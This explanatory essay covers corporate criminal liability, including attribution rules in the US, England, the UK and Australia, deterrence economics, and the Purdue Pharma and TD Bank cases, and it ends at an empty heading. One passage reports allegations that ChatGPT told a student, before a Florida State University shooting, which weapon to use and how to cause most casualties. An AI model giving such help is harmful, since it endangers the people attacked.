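# Corporate criminal liability and internal oversight, from ordinary companies to frontier AI developers

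## What it means to convict a company

Corporate criminal liability means that a company itself can be found guilty of a crime and punished, separately from anyone who works for it. A prosecutor can charge the company, the people in it, or both. Courts have convicted Volkswagen for cheating on emissions tests and Exxon over the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, though prosecutions of companies remain fairly uncommon in the United States, as AFP reported in *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026). When a company pays a fine, the money ultimately comes from its owners, many of whom may have known nothing of the crime. The main economic defense of punishing companies is that the threat of this loss gives owners and directors a reason to build checks that catch wrongdoing early.

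### The company in law

A company is a legal person, which means it can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Its shareholders own it and elect a board of directors, which appoints and oversees the senior managers who run the business. Shareholders ordinarily have limited liability, meaning they risk only what they invested. If the company owes more than it has, neither its creditors nor a government collecting a fine can normally take the rest from the shareholders' own savings.

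Directors and officers owe shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully on their behalf. The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, the rulebook for US federal prosecutors in company cases, calls shareholders the corporation's "true owners" and warns that a case against a company can harm blameless investors and employees.

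A court can seize the assets of a legal person, such as a company, but cannot imprison it. A company also has no mind of its own, so every legal system needs an attribution rule to determine whose acts and state of mind count as the company's. These rules differ considerably between countries.

### Criminal, civil and regulatory liability

The same conduct can expose a company to a civil lawsuit, a regulator's penalty and a criminal prosecution. In a lawsuit, a victim usually seeks compensation and normally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. A regulator, such as an environmental or securities agency, seeks penalties under the statutes it enforces, generally without having to meet the criminal standard of proof. In a criminal case, the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. For most serious crimes, it must also prove mens rea, a guilty state of mind such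 as intent, knowledge or recklessness.

Buell (2022), in *A Restatement of Corporate Criminal Liability's Theory and Research Agenda*, points out that civil and regulatory law could impose on a company every legal sanction that a criminal court can. On this view, criminal liability is justified only if it adds something else. Buell argues that it adds blame, because a criminal case is the most powerful legal means of exposing wrongdoing and attributing it to the institution. People whose income and self-respect depend on their employer's good name will want to avoid that blame. Prosecuting a single manager does not have the same effect, because colleagues can treat the crime as that manager's alone.

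Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, had reviewed the economic literature and found only a weak case for distinguishing corporate criminal liability from corporate civil liability. Buell's article sets out a research agenda but offers no measurements that refute this finding, and it leaves open questions including how reputational harm works and whom it affects. Much of the economic argument for punishing companies therefore applies to any large liability, criminal or civil. The stigma of a conviction may add to the effect, but by how much is uncertain.

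Under Department of Justice rules, US prosecutors deciding whether to charge a company should consider whether a civil or regulatory action would adequately deter, punish and rehabilitate it. They should also consider how likely the authority responsible for that action would be to impose an effective sanction.

### What a convicted company can suffer

A court can fine a convicted company, order it to pay restitution (repayment to victims) and order forfeiture, which means giving up property connected with the crime, such as its proceeds. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*, a statistical summary for fiscal year 2025, covers 110 organizations that federal courts sentenced that year. Of these, 71% received a fine, 28% had to pay restitution and 14% had to forfeit money. The median fine was $500,000, but a handful of very large cases raised the average to about $38 million.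 In the Commission's fuller tables, six money-laundering fines make up more than half of the roughly $3 billion total.

Probation is more common than a fine, and 76% of the 110 organizations received it. A company on probation spends a period under court supervision, with conditions. The federal sentencing guidelines, in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), recommend probation when a judge needs it to ensure that the company carries out the rest of its sentence or takes steps to make another crime less likely. A judge can order a product recall or a clean-up. If the future harm from the offense can be reasonably estimated, the judge can make the company set up a trust fund large enough to address it. Courts ordered 16% of the organizations to develop a compliance program, which is the formal rules, training, monitoring and reporting lines meant to keep a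 company within the law.

A company may also have to accept a monitor, an outsider who checks that it reforms. Under Department of Justice rules, prosecutors should weigh a monitor's benefits against its cost and should not use one as a punishment.

Government agencies and regulators, rather than the sentencing court, impose some of the heaviest consequences of a conviction. An agency can exclude a convicted company from public contracts or federally funded health programs under its own rules, a step known as debarment. A regulator may withdraw a license the company needs, such as a bank's charter. Losing contracts or a charter could matter more to a defense contractor or a bank than the fine.

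Conviction can also end a company. If the company operated mainly for a criminal purpose or by criminal means, the guidelines call for a fine high enough to take everything it owns.

### Guilty pleas and deferred prosecution agreements

Few of these cases go to trial. In a guilty plea, the company admits the crime in court, usually on terms its lawyers negotiated with prosecutors, and the judge convicts and sentences it. In fiscal 2025, 101 of the 110 organizations pleaded guilty, and the other nine went before a jury.

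In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges but suspend them, and later drop them if the company pays and reforms. People often use the term loosely for non-prosecution agreements too, in which prosecutors file no charges as long as the company keeps its promises. In its rules, the Department of Justice describes both as a middle course for cases in which a conviction would badly hurt employees, pensioners or customers who had no part in the crime.

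The Sentencing Commission does not count such agreements, which limits what its figures can show. Two-thirds of the organizations sentenced in fiscal 2025 had fewer than 50 employees, and only 7% were publicly traded. The economic argument is mostly about large companies with outside shareholders and professional boards, which make up a small part of the conviction statistics.

### Purdue Pharma's sentence

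On April 28, 2026, Madeline Cox Arleo, a federal judge in Newark, New Jersey, sentenced Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. The company had pleaded guilty in November 2020 to three felony conspiracies, one to defraud the United States and violate federal drug law and two to violate the law against kickbacks in health care. According to the Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*, Purdue spent a decade marketing opioids to hundreds of prescribers it had good reason to think were prescribing them without a legitimate medical purpose, and it paid kickbacks to doctors through a speaker program. It also told the Drug Enforcement Administration that it had an effective program to keep its drugs off the black market, but later admitted that it did not.

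The sentence consisted of a $3.544 billion fine and $2 billion in forfeiture. The federal government will collect about 4% of that total. The fine became one of many creditors' claims in Purdue's bankruptcy. The department agreed to credit up to $1.775 billion against the forfeiture for value that passes to state, local and tribal governments, provided that a company run for the public benefit replaces Purdue. The federal government agreed to collect the remaining $225 million, as Mulvihill (2026) reported in *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve*. Under the settlement, Purdue ceases to exist and Knoa Pharma, a new company whose board the states appoint, takes its place.

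No one went to prison, because prosecutors had charged only the company. Arleo said at the hearing that "those who started the epidemic will not serve a sentence". By contrast, in 62% of the cases in the fiscal 2025 statistics, prosecutors had separately indicted at least one related individual.

Purdue's owners, members of the Sackler family, will contribute up to $7 billion over 15 years under the settlement of thousands of civil lawsuits. They received about $10.7 billion from the company between 2008 and 2018, nearly half of which, they said, went to taxes on behalf of the business. The criminal fine, however, was a claim on the company, which by 2026 had far less than it owed.

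Purdue is an extreme case, but inability to pay is common. In fiscal 2025, 23 organizations, about one in five, could not pay their fine in full, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's tables.

### *New York Central* and the innocent stockholder

People have complained that a company's punishment falls on the wrong people since at least 1909, when the U.S. Supreme Court established the modern American rule in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States*. Railroads at the time had to publish their freight rates and charge every customer the same. The published rate for sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds. Two traffic managers at the New York Central agreed to refund five cents of it on sugar bound for one Detroit dealer, so that the dealer would not ship by water. A jury convicted the railroad and its assistant traffic manager on six counts.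 The fines came to $6,000 for the manager and $108,000 for the company.

The railroad challenged the Elkins Act of 1903, which made it liable for its employees' violations. Its lawyers argued that fining the company punished innocent stockholders and took their property without a hearing. They added that neither the board nor the stockholders had authorized the refunds or could lawfully have authorized a crime. Older authority supported them, since William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, had written that a corporation cannot commit a crime, though its members can.

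The Court upheld the conviction. Civil law already made companies liable for wrongs their employees committed in the course of their work, and the justices thought that doing the same in criminal law went only a step further. Because a company profits from its agents' dealings and can act only through them, the justices saw no good reason against attributing the agents' knowledge and purposes to it. They also noted that laws against refunds had failed when only individuals faced punishment, because the railroads got the benefit. Companies carried on nearly all interstate commerce, so the justices reasoned that exempting them would remove the only effective means of control. The Court did accept that a corporation, by its nature, cannot commit some crimes.

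The justices did not deny that stockholders would bear the fine, but answered that public policy justified punishing the company. Their argument depended on the factual claim that punishing individuals alone had not worked, for which they cited common knowledge and the reports of the federal railroad regulator. They did not argue that fines would lead boards to supervise their managers better. That aim is explicit in the federal sentencing guidelines for organizations, in force since 1991. The U.S. Sentencing Commission designed them so that the penalties for companies and their agents, taken together, would give organizations incentives to maintain "internal mechanisms for preventing, detecting, and reporting criminal conduct".

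### The argument as a chain

Buell describes the reasoning behind this as a very old idea. Managers treat the company's possible liability as a cost worth avoiding, so they spend money and attention on preventing violations and on discovering the ones they fail to prevent. Discovery matters because employees who expect their employer to catch them are less likely to break the law. For a company with outside shareholders and a board, the argument has five links:

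1. Criminal liability costs the company money, in penalties and often in lost business.
2. The loss falls on the shareholders.
3. The directors, who answer to the shareholders, respond to the threat of that loss.
4. The company's internal checks improve. These are whatever it does to prevent, detect, report and stop wrongdoing by its own people or systems, including its compliance program.
5. Wrongdoing falls.

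Any of the links can fail. The company may be unable to pay, as Purdue was. Shareholders may have taken their profits out, or sold their shares, before the penalty arrives. Directors may know too little about the business to respond, or may judge that prosecution is too unlikely to worry about. The checks they pay for may exist mainly on paper. Purdue could show the regulator a program against diversion, but the program did not work. Even sound checks may do little when the people at the top are the ones breaking the law. Each link needs its own evidence. A study showing that share prices drop after an indictment, for instance, would not show whether any board changed what it did.

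Economists and lawyers worked out this argument for ordinary companies such as railroads, banks and drug makers. Its newest and least tested application is to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI, one of these developers. Investigators say that before a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, the accused student asked OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, which weapon to use and where and when he could cause the most casualties, and that it answered. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT bears any responsibility. The earlier corporate convictions that AFP lists all involved choices by executives, salespeople or engineers, whereas the conduct at issue in Florida came from a product. A board that wanted to prevent such conduct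 would need checks on how a model behaves as well as on what employees do.

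## How a company becomes guilty

The threat of criminal liability can reach shareholders and directors only if the law attributes someone's crime to the company. Attribution rules differ, so the same false entry by the same employee can make a company guilty in Virginia but not in Devon. Depending on the rule, the quality of the company's internal checks may decide the verdict or have no effect on it.

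One example shows how the rules below differ. A company is about to launch a product. A mid-level engineer finds that nobody has run a required safety test, and enters a passing result in the safety record to keep the launch date. The head of the engineer's department neither knows about the entry nor takes part in it. The company has trained its staff to keep honest records, but nobody checks the records. If intentionally falsifying such a record is a crime, the engineer is guilty under every rule. The department head is guilty under none of them, and whether the company is guilty depends on the rule.

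### Respondeat superior

In US federal courts, a company is guilty if an employee or other agent commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. Lawyers call this respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". Prosecutors do not have to show that any director or senior manager knew about the crime.

Courts read both conditions broadly. The civil rule that the U.S. Supreme Court borrowed in *New York Central* covered acts against an employer's express orders, and criminal courts have kept that part of the rule. *Caring About Corporate Due Care* (2020), an article critical of the doctrine, cites a 1972 case in which an appeals court upheld Hilton Hotels' liability for conduct that company policy forbade. According to the same article, a potential benefit to the company is enough, even if the crime substantially harms it.

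The Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Automated Medical Laboratories Inc* (1985) closely resembles the engineer's case. The company collected and sold blood plasma through eight centers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had twice closed its center in Richmond, Virginia, for taking too much blood from donors and keeping incomplete records. The company set up a compliance office under a regional manager, Hugo Partucci, to inspect its centers and correct violations. When the inspectors found serious problems in Richmond, they falsified the logs or told staff to do so. Some entries recorded equipment tests that nobody had run.

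The company argued on appeal that no officer or director had taken part in the falsification or authorized it. The court upheld the convictions anyway, because agents acting within their authority had committed the crimes. The company also argued that Partucci had acted out of personal ambition. According to a Justice Department memo that quotes the ruling, the court answered that his advancement depended on the company's well-being and on its staying out of trouble with the FDA. The fine was only $1,000, but the compliance office's own staff had committed the crimes, which shows how little having such an office counts toward a company's innocence.

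Business groups tried to change the rule in a 2009 case against Ionia Management, a shipping company whose crew had made false entries in a ship's records and lied to the Coast Guard. They argued that prosecutors should have to prove that the company lacked effective policies to deter and detect crime. The federal appeals court in New York refused, as Holland & Knight's *U.S. Appellate Court Opinion Has Broad Implications for the Shipping Industry* (2009) recounts. It also rejected the defense's attempt to limit liability to the acts of managerial employees. According to Perkins Coie's *Second Circuit Says No Cutback on Corporate Criminal Liability*, the court relied on its own 1989 ruling that a compliance program, however extensive, does not immunize a company.

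The company in the example is therefore guilty. Keeping the safety record was part of the engineer's job, and meeting the launch date helped the company, even if the engineer also hoped for a bonus. The training does not affect guilt, and neither would careful record checks that the engineer had evaded. Prosecutors can consider such efforts when deciding whether to charge the company, and a judge can consider them when setting the fine. Whether they should be a complete defense is disputed.

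### The "directing mind and will"

English courts took a much narrower view of corporate guilt for crimes that require mens rea. A company was guilty only if the person with the guilty mind was its "directing mind and will", which normally meant the board, the managing director and perhaps a few other senior officers. The leading case, the House of Lords' *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), concerned the price of a packet of washing powder.

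In September 1969 a Tesco store in Northwich advertised washing powder at a shilling off. When the reduced packets sold out, an assistant refilled the shelf with full-price ones and didn't tell the store manager. The manager wrote "All special offers O.K." in the store's record of checks without looking at that shelf. A pensioner had to pay the full price and complained.

Misleading customers about a price was an offense without proof of intent, but the statute gave a defense to a business that had taken all reasonable precautions if the fault lay with "another person". Tesco had hundreds of stores, and a branch inspector, an area controller and a regional director stood between each store manager and the board. The Lords allowed the appeal, holding that the manager was "another person" rather than the company and that Tesco's system of training and inspection was good enough.

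Internal checks mattered in *Tesco* because the statute had a diligence defense. Later courts applied the case's account of who counts as the company to crimes with no such defense. The quality of a company's checks does not matter for those crimes, so if the wrongdoer is too junior, the company is innocent even if it had no checks.

One of the judges, Lord Reid, considered the argument that convicting a careful employer would induce it to do more. He asked how an employer could do more if it had already done all it could. He added that magistrates would be failing in their duty if they accepted "a paper scheme and perfunctory efforts to enforce it". His objection to convicting careful employers holds only if courts can tell a real system from one that exists only on paper. Within weeks, a member of Parliament named Fletcher-Cooke complained that nobody had expected a large firm to escape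 "simply by blaming one of its managers", according to Hansard (1971), the official record of debates. The minister replied that the decision had not significantly weakened the law.

The English counterpart to the plasma case is the Court of Appeal's *St Regis Paper Company Ltd v R* (2011). Mr. Steer, the technical manager of a paper mill in Devon, falsified daily records of the solids the mill released into a river. A jury convicted him and the company of intentionally making false entries, but the Court of Appeal quashed the company's convictions. The mill was the smallest of five, and Steer reported to an operations manager, who reported to the mill's managing director, who reported to divisional managers. Company policy gave him no discretion to falsify anything. He was plainly not in sole charge of part of the business, so his intention was not the company's.

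The jury could convict the company because of an earlier ruling by a different judge, who feared that a narrower attribution rule would make the pollution rules ineffective. The appeal judges disagreed, noting that St Regis had already pleaded guilty to fourteen breaches of its permit. Those were strict liability offenses, so prosecutors did not have to prove a guilty mind. The judges accepted that a court may read a particular statute as calling for a wider attribution rule. In an earlier price-fixing case, for example, companies were liable for contempt of court because their employees had made deals against express instructions. But the pollution rules could not be read that way, because they separated strict liability offenses from those that required intent.

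Under *St Regis*, the company in the example would probably be acquitted of falsifying the record. It could still be guilty of launching an untested product if the law makes that a strict liability offense.

### The senior manager test

Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since June 29, 2026, extends liability further down the hierarchy. If a senior manager commits any offense while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the organization commits it too. The *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* introduced the same test for a list of economic crimes such as fraud and false accounting. Section 250 replaces that provision and drops the list, as the law firm CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains. The directing mind rule remains an alternative route to conviction, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq.

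According to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), a senior manager is anyone with a significant role in deciding how to run all or a substantial part of the organization's activities, or in actually running them. Job titles are not decisive, so a regional manager or the head of a division could qualify. The company can be guilty even if it did not authorize the crime, as long as the act was of a type that the manager had authority to perform or that someone in that position would ordinarily perform. A finance chief who lies about the accounts meets this condition, because making statements about the accounts is part of the job.

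The Act has no defense for a company with good internal checks, although prosecutors will consider them when deciding whether a case is in the public interest. Prosecutors also do not have to show that the manager meant to benefit the company, so a company could in principle be guilty of a fraud in which its manager stole from it.

Under this test the company in the example is probably innocent. A mid-level engineer does not run a substantial part of its activities. The department head may well do so, but has committed no crime to attribute to the company. If the head had told the engineer to enter the false result, both would be guilty. The company would be guilty too if the head counts as a senior manager, even if its training and record checks were excellent.

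The paper *Corporate Criminal Liability Under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025* criticizes this dependence on rank. It gives the example of a well-run ferry company whose senior manager, drunk and tired, presses the wrong button for the bow doors and falls asleep, and the ferry capsizes. If the manager is guilty of manslaughter, so is the company. The same mistake by a junior manager would not make the company guilty. The criticism applies to the law as enacted, because Parliament passed the provision unchanged, according to Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

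It is hard to predict how often prosecutors will use the test. According to the same critical paper, France extended corporate liability to all crimes in 2004, and its recorded convictions of companies rose from 200 in 2000 to 5,000 in 2015. French law differs in requiring that the crime be committed on the company's behalf. Osborne Clarke wrote in July 2026 that British prosecutors had not yet brought a case under the 2023 version, so no court had ruled on how senior someone must be to count as a senior manager.

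### Failure-to-prevent offenses

Britain also has offenses that make a company guilty of failing to prevent someone else's crime. Section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010 applies when someone who performs services for a business bribes another person to win or keep business, or a business advantage, for it. The business is guilty unless it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. In 2018 a London jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment contractor, after rejecting its argument that its controls were adequate for a firm of its size.

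Section 199 of the 2023 Act applies the model to fraud. It has been in effect since September 1, 2025, as Dechert's *The UK's New Failure to Prevent Fraud Offence* (2025) notes. Its main elements are these:

- The company is a large organization, meaning that in the previous financial year it met at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. For a parent company, the test looks at the whole group.
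- An employee, agent, subsidiary or other person performing services for the company commits a fraud offense on the Act's list.
- That person intends to benefit the company, directly or indirectly, or a client to whom they provide services on its behalf.

The wrongdoer's rank doesn't matter. The company has a defense if it proves that it had prevention procedures that were reasonable in all the circumstances, or that it was reasonable to have none. The Home Office's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* guidance describes suitable procedures but is only advisory. The penalty is a fine, and the Act makes the offense eligible for a deferred prosecution agreement.

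The engineer paid no bribe, so section 7 does not apply. Section 199 covers only listed frauds, and a false entry in a safety log is not in itself one of them. But if the engineer knew a customer would see the record before paying, and falsified it to secure the payment, that could be fraud by false representation, which is on the list. A large company would then be guilty unless it could justify its procedures. Its lawyers would point to the training, and prosecutors would ask why nobody compared the safety records with the test data when a launch date depended on them.

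If the false entry broke only a safety law, the company would not be liable under either offense. The critical paper on the 2025 bill proposes closing such gaps with a failure-to-prevent offense that covers all crimes and allows a procedures defense. For deliberate crimes, it would also require an intention to benefit the company commercially. This offense would treat the engineer and the department head alike, which seems to me a clear advantage over section 250 if the aim is better internal checks.

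### Corporate culture in Australia

Australia's federal Criminal Code, enacted in 1995, has separate tests for the act and the state of mind. A company is responsible for a physical act that an employee commits within the scope of the job. For a crime that requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, prosecutors must also prove that the company expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorized or permitted the offense.

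Under Australia's Criminal Code, prosecutors can prove a company's fault by showing that the board, or a manager senior enough to represent company policy, committed or permitted the offense. They can also rely on corporate culture, which the Code defines as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice, either in the company generally or in the part of it where the offense took place. The company is at fault if its culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offense, or if it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. One relevant factor is whether the employee who committed the offense reasonably believed that a senior manager would have permitted it.

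The result for the engineer's employer would depend on evidence beyond the facts given. If managers in the department routinely praised people for meeting launch dates and never asked how, a jury might find a culture that tolerated false records. The company's training would be evidence against that finding. The department head's ignorance would not protect the company, since the culture of a single department can be enough. Australian prosecutors have to prove that a company's culture was unsound, whereas a British company that relies on its fraud procedures as a defense has to prove that they were sound. The Australian idea has influenced scholars more than verdicts, because courts have rarely applied the culture provisions and the provisions do not cover some important offenses in financial services law.

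### When the missing control is the crime

Some American statutes require companies to have particular controls and make it a crime not to have them. The Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to run an anti-money-laundering program with, at a minimum, internal policies and controls, a compliance officer, ongoing training and an independent audit. A bank that willfully fails to maintain such a program commits a crime, even if no customer launders any money.

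On October 10, 2024, TD Bank's main US subsidiary pleaded guilty to a conspiracy whose aims included failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program, failing to report cash transactions accurately, and laundering money. Its US holding company pleaded guilty to causing the first two failures. According to the Department of Justice, the bank left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, outside its automated monitoring between January 2018 and April 2024. Executives had held budgets flat while the business grew, and regulators and internal auditors had repeatedly raised concerns about the monitoring. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts. The bank agreed to pay the department more than $1.8 billion, and regulators' penalties brought the total to about $3 billion.

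Warnings from auditors matter because prosecutors must prove willfulness, and an executive who has read one cannot easily claim that the gap was unintentional. Federal securities law similarly makes it a crime for a company with publicly traded securities to knowingly fail to implement a system of internal accounting controls.

Neither statute covers the engineer's safety record. If Congress passed a law like the Bank Secrecy Act for safety testing, the company's training would satisfy only one of the four minimum requirements. Prosecutors could charge the company over the missing record checks if they could show that someone responsible had willfully left them out. They could use the false entry as evidence but would not need it.

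### What the rules reward

If the department head had instead ordered the false entry, the rules that depend on senior people's guilt would give a different result from those that depend on the company's checks.

| Rule | Is the company guilty if the engineer acted alone? | If the department head ordered it? | Can good checks prevent conviction once the crime has happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondeat superior (US) | Yes | Yes | No |
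| Directing mind and will (England) | No | Probably not, since the head answers to superiors | No |
| Senior manager test (UK) | Probably not | Yes, if the head is a senior manager | No |
| Failure to prevent fraud (UK) | Only if the entry was part of a listed fraud and the company is large | Same | Yes, if the company proves they were reasonable |
| Corporate culture (Australia) | Depends on the culture | Probably, if the head is senior enough | Yes, in many cases |
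| Bank Secrecy Act (US) | No, the Act does not cover safety records | No | Adequate checks mean there is no offense |

Under the directing mind rule and the senior manager test, a company can benefit when its leaders know little. A department head who asks to see the test data may discover the false entry, and if the head then helps to conceal it, the company may become guilty under section 250. The company avoids this risk if the head never asks. Long chains of command also help, as they helped St Regis. The incentive to stay ignorant is limited because courts can treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge, and because a manager who finds a false record and stops the launch has committed no crime. The danger that managers will avoid asking is greatest where they suspect that they would be tempted to let the launch go ahead.

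Under respondeat superior, a company can be convicted even if its leaders didn't know about the crime and its internal checks were good. Those checks are still valuable because they help prevent crimes and win leniency when one occurs.

Failure-to-prevent offenses, and to a lesser extent the Australian provisions, require courts to judge a company's internal checks. A department head's ignorance can then count against the company, because prosecutors can ask why nobody was looking. But these laws also create uncertainty, because a jury has to judge, after something has gone wrong, what precautions were reasonable beforehand. A company with an impressive manual may also persuade the jury that it carried out checks that existed only on paper.

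## Why punish the firm when its managers can be punished

The engineer who falsified the safety record is guilty under every attribution rule. The state could fine or imprison the engineer without punishing the company. Economists who also want to punish the company begin with a general account of how penalties deter.

### The expected penalty

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968, that people commit a crime if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. Both the size of a penalty and the chance of having to pay it therefore matter. The expected penalty is the product of the two, so a $1,000 fine that one offender in ten has to pay has an expected cost of $100.

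Suppose a crime earns a company $10 million, harms outsiders by $40 million, and leads to a fine only 5% of the time. To remove the profit, the expected fine must exceed $10 million, so the fine itself must exceed $10 million divided by 0.05, or $200 million. Lawmakers might instead want the expected fine to match the harm. Friedman (1981) quotes the legal scholar Richard Posner's version of this rule, in which the penalty equals the social cost of the act divided by the probability of punishment. Under that rule, the fine would be $800 million.

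A fine slightly above $200 million is enough to deter managers who are deciding on the company's behalf whether to commit the crime. The larger fine of $800 million matters when the company is deciding how much to spend on internal checks. Suppose an employee will commit the crime unless the company buys a $15 million monitoring system. With the smaller fine, the expected penalty barely exceeds the $10 million the crime brings in, so the company has no reason to buy the system. With the larger fine, the company expects a net loss of $30 million if the crime happens, so it buys the system.

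Becker noticed that catching offenders is expensive, whereas a fine costs society very little because the money only changes hands. If offenders are indifferent to risk, a government can save money by catching fewer of them and raising the fine to compensate. But this works only while offenders can pay, so Becker concluded that the state has to add prison or some other punishment when the harm exceeds what they own.

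### What the employer can do

Few employees could pay $200 million. Kraakman treats this inability to pay as the standard reason for holding employers liable for what their employees do. If only the employee is liable, the company's sole cost is the extra pay employees demand for bearing that risk, and employees with few assets will not demand much. The company keeps the proceeds and has no reason to urge more care.

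Companies also have information and powers that the state lacks. They already supervise their staff, and they can usually dismiss someone on suspicion alone, as Coffee pointed out in *No Soul to Damn* (1981), an article on corporate punishment. An outsider may find it very hard to work out which of many employees caused a harm, but a company that faces the penalty may be able to identify the culprit. If it can't, it can still change its training or hiring.

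The company also sets the pay, targets and promotions that can make a crime attractive. Coffee described large companies in which headquarters orders a division to raise profits by 15% and leaves the manager to work out how. Suppose the manager can win a foreign contract only by paying a bribe, and regards a conviction as three times as bad as dismissal. If the chance of conviction for bribery is 25% and the chance of dismissal for losing the contract is 75%, the two risks are equally bad. If headquarters makes dismissal any more likely, the bribe becomes the safer choice.

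Prosecuting only the manager would leave that pressure in place. Senior executives could express shock, appoint a replacement and demand the same results. Coffee admitted that he had deliberately exaggerated this picture, which relies heavily on press reports and case studies from the 1960s and 1970s. But even if it fits only some companies, it shows why tougher sentences for middle managers may achieve little when their employer keeps pressing them for results.

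In some cases there is no guilty individual to prosecute. Suppose one engineer knows that a safety test failed, a second fills in the record on the assumption that it passed, and a manager signs the record in good faith. Nobody has lied, yet the company has sent out a false record. Kraakman accepts that employees' actions can together amount to a civil wrong even when no employee is culpable, and thinks the company is then best seen as liable for management's failure to supervise. Criminal law has more trouble with such cases because it usually requires a guilty mind (mens rea). In 1987 the federal appeals court in Boston let a jury combine what different employees of the Bank of New England knew, but other courts have been wary of finding criminal intent by combining the states of mind of employees who are each innocent.

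### The deterrence trap

Companies have much more money than their employees, but they can run out too. Suppose the company in the $10 million example is worth $150 million. Because of limited liability, that is the most its shareholders can lose, whether through fines, lawsuits or a ruined reputation. With a 5% chance of punishment, their expected loss is at most $7.5 million, so the crime still pays. Raising the maximum fine to $800 million would not change this.

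Coffee named this problem the deterrence trap. He thought it would be common, because many corporate crimes are easy to hide. People who buy an unsafe product often never learn of the danger, and it is seldom clear who filled an illegal waste dump. Price-fixing is easier to discover because it takes several companies, and any of their employees may talk.

A higher chance of detection would deter the company where a bigger fine would not. If the authorities caught 7% of offenders instead of 5%, the $150 million company would face an expected loss of up to $10.5 million, and the crime would no longer be profitable. For the expected loss to match the $40 million harm, the authorities would have to catch about 27%.

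Large fines also do damage well before they exceed what a company can pay. Coffee traced this "overspill" from shareholders to bondholders and other creditors, then to workers who lose their jobs, and finally to customers who pay higher prices. Judges know this and impose smaller fines. In the cases over the 1950s electrical equipment price-fixing conspiracy, the average corporate fine was $16,550.

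For big companies, this reluctance now seems a bigger obstacle than the trap itself. In *Crime and the Corporation* (2022), Coffee cites the law professor Brandon Garrett's finding that fines on public companies between 2001 and 2012 averaged only 0.04% of their market value. Coffee also gives the example of Standard Chartered, a bank that allegedly hid about $240 billion in transactions with Iranian clients and made some $7 billion from them. It paid $674 million in civil and criminal penalties. On those figures, the violations would have been profitable even if the bank had been certain to be caught. With a 25% chance of detection, the penalty would have had to reach $28 billion to cancel out the expected gain, and Coffee thinks a penalty that large would almost certainly have bankrupted the bank. The trap explains why nobody imposed it, but doesn't explain why the bank paid less than a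 tenth of what it had gained.

### Fines paid in shares

Coffee's remedy, which he proposed in 1981 and still defends, is the equity fine. The court orders the company to issue new shares to a fund for crime victims, and the fund sells them. If a company is worth $20 billion and has 80 million shares, the court can impose a $4 billion fine by making it issue 20 million more. The fund then owns a fifth of the company, and the existing shareholders' stake falls from $20 billion to $16 billion. The company keeps its cash, so the fine gives it no new reason to lay off workers or default on its debts.

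A fine in shares can also be larger than one in cash. The share price of a young, fast-growing company reflects the profits investors expect in future years, and no bank would lend it the value of its shares to pay a fine. Coffee expected executives to dislike equity fines because their own stock options would lose value and a large block of shares for sale would make a hostile takeover easier.

Equity fines would only partly solve the deterrence trap, though Coffee wrote that they could "outflank" it. If the $150 million company could raise only $40 million in cash, a cash fine would have an expected cost of at most $2 million. A fine that took every share, and so the company's whole value, would raise this to $7.5 million, which is still less than the $10 million gain. Equity fines help most where a company's market value far exceeds the cash it can raise, and where judges have kept fines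 low to protect jobs. According to Coffee, Scotland and Australia have formally studied the idea, but he sees little prospect of it in the United States.

### When managers need penalties of their own

A company can often reimburse a manager's fine, so that shareholders pay it, but it cannot serve a manager's prison sentence. The threat of prison therefore deters managers even when the company is insolvent. Coffee adds that managers usually receive little of what a corporate crime earns, so a penalty far too small to deter the company may deter them.

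Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, show that employees may need to face public penalties even if the company pays for all the harm it causes. In their example, an accident would cause $500,000 of harm, and its probability is 4% if an employee is careless and 1% if the employee takes care. Taking care costs the employee $2,000 in effort but is worthwhile because it reduces the expected harm from $20,000 to $5,000.

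The company wants its employees to take care, but its harshest penalty after an accident is to withhold their wages. To attract a careful worker, it must offer $32,323, which leaves the worker with an average of $30,000 after the cost of care and the small risk of losing the wage. A careless worker on the same contract averages $31,030, so employees are careless. The company's total cost, including expected damages, is then $50,000 per worker.

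If the state can also take $100,000 of the employee's own assets after an accident, the company has to raise the wage to $33,333 to compensate for the risk of the fine. A careful worker still averages $30,000, but a careless one averages only $28,000, so workers take care. The company's cost drops to $38,000 even if it remains liable for the full harm. It drops to $37,000 if the court subtracts the employee's fine from what the company owes, which Polinsky and Shavell recommend so that the company does not pay for more than the harm. They also recommend prison where fines are still too weak and imprisonment does not cost society too much.

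In this model the company wants to avoid the accident because it always pays for the harm. But a company with a 5% chance of being punished for a crime may want the crime to succeed, and may even reward the employee for taking the risk. The model's example shows that liability for the company cannot always replace penalties for its employees, but it doesn't show that those penalties would be enough if the company escaped punishment.

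### The responsible corporate officer

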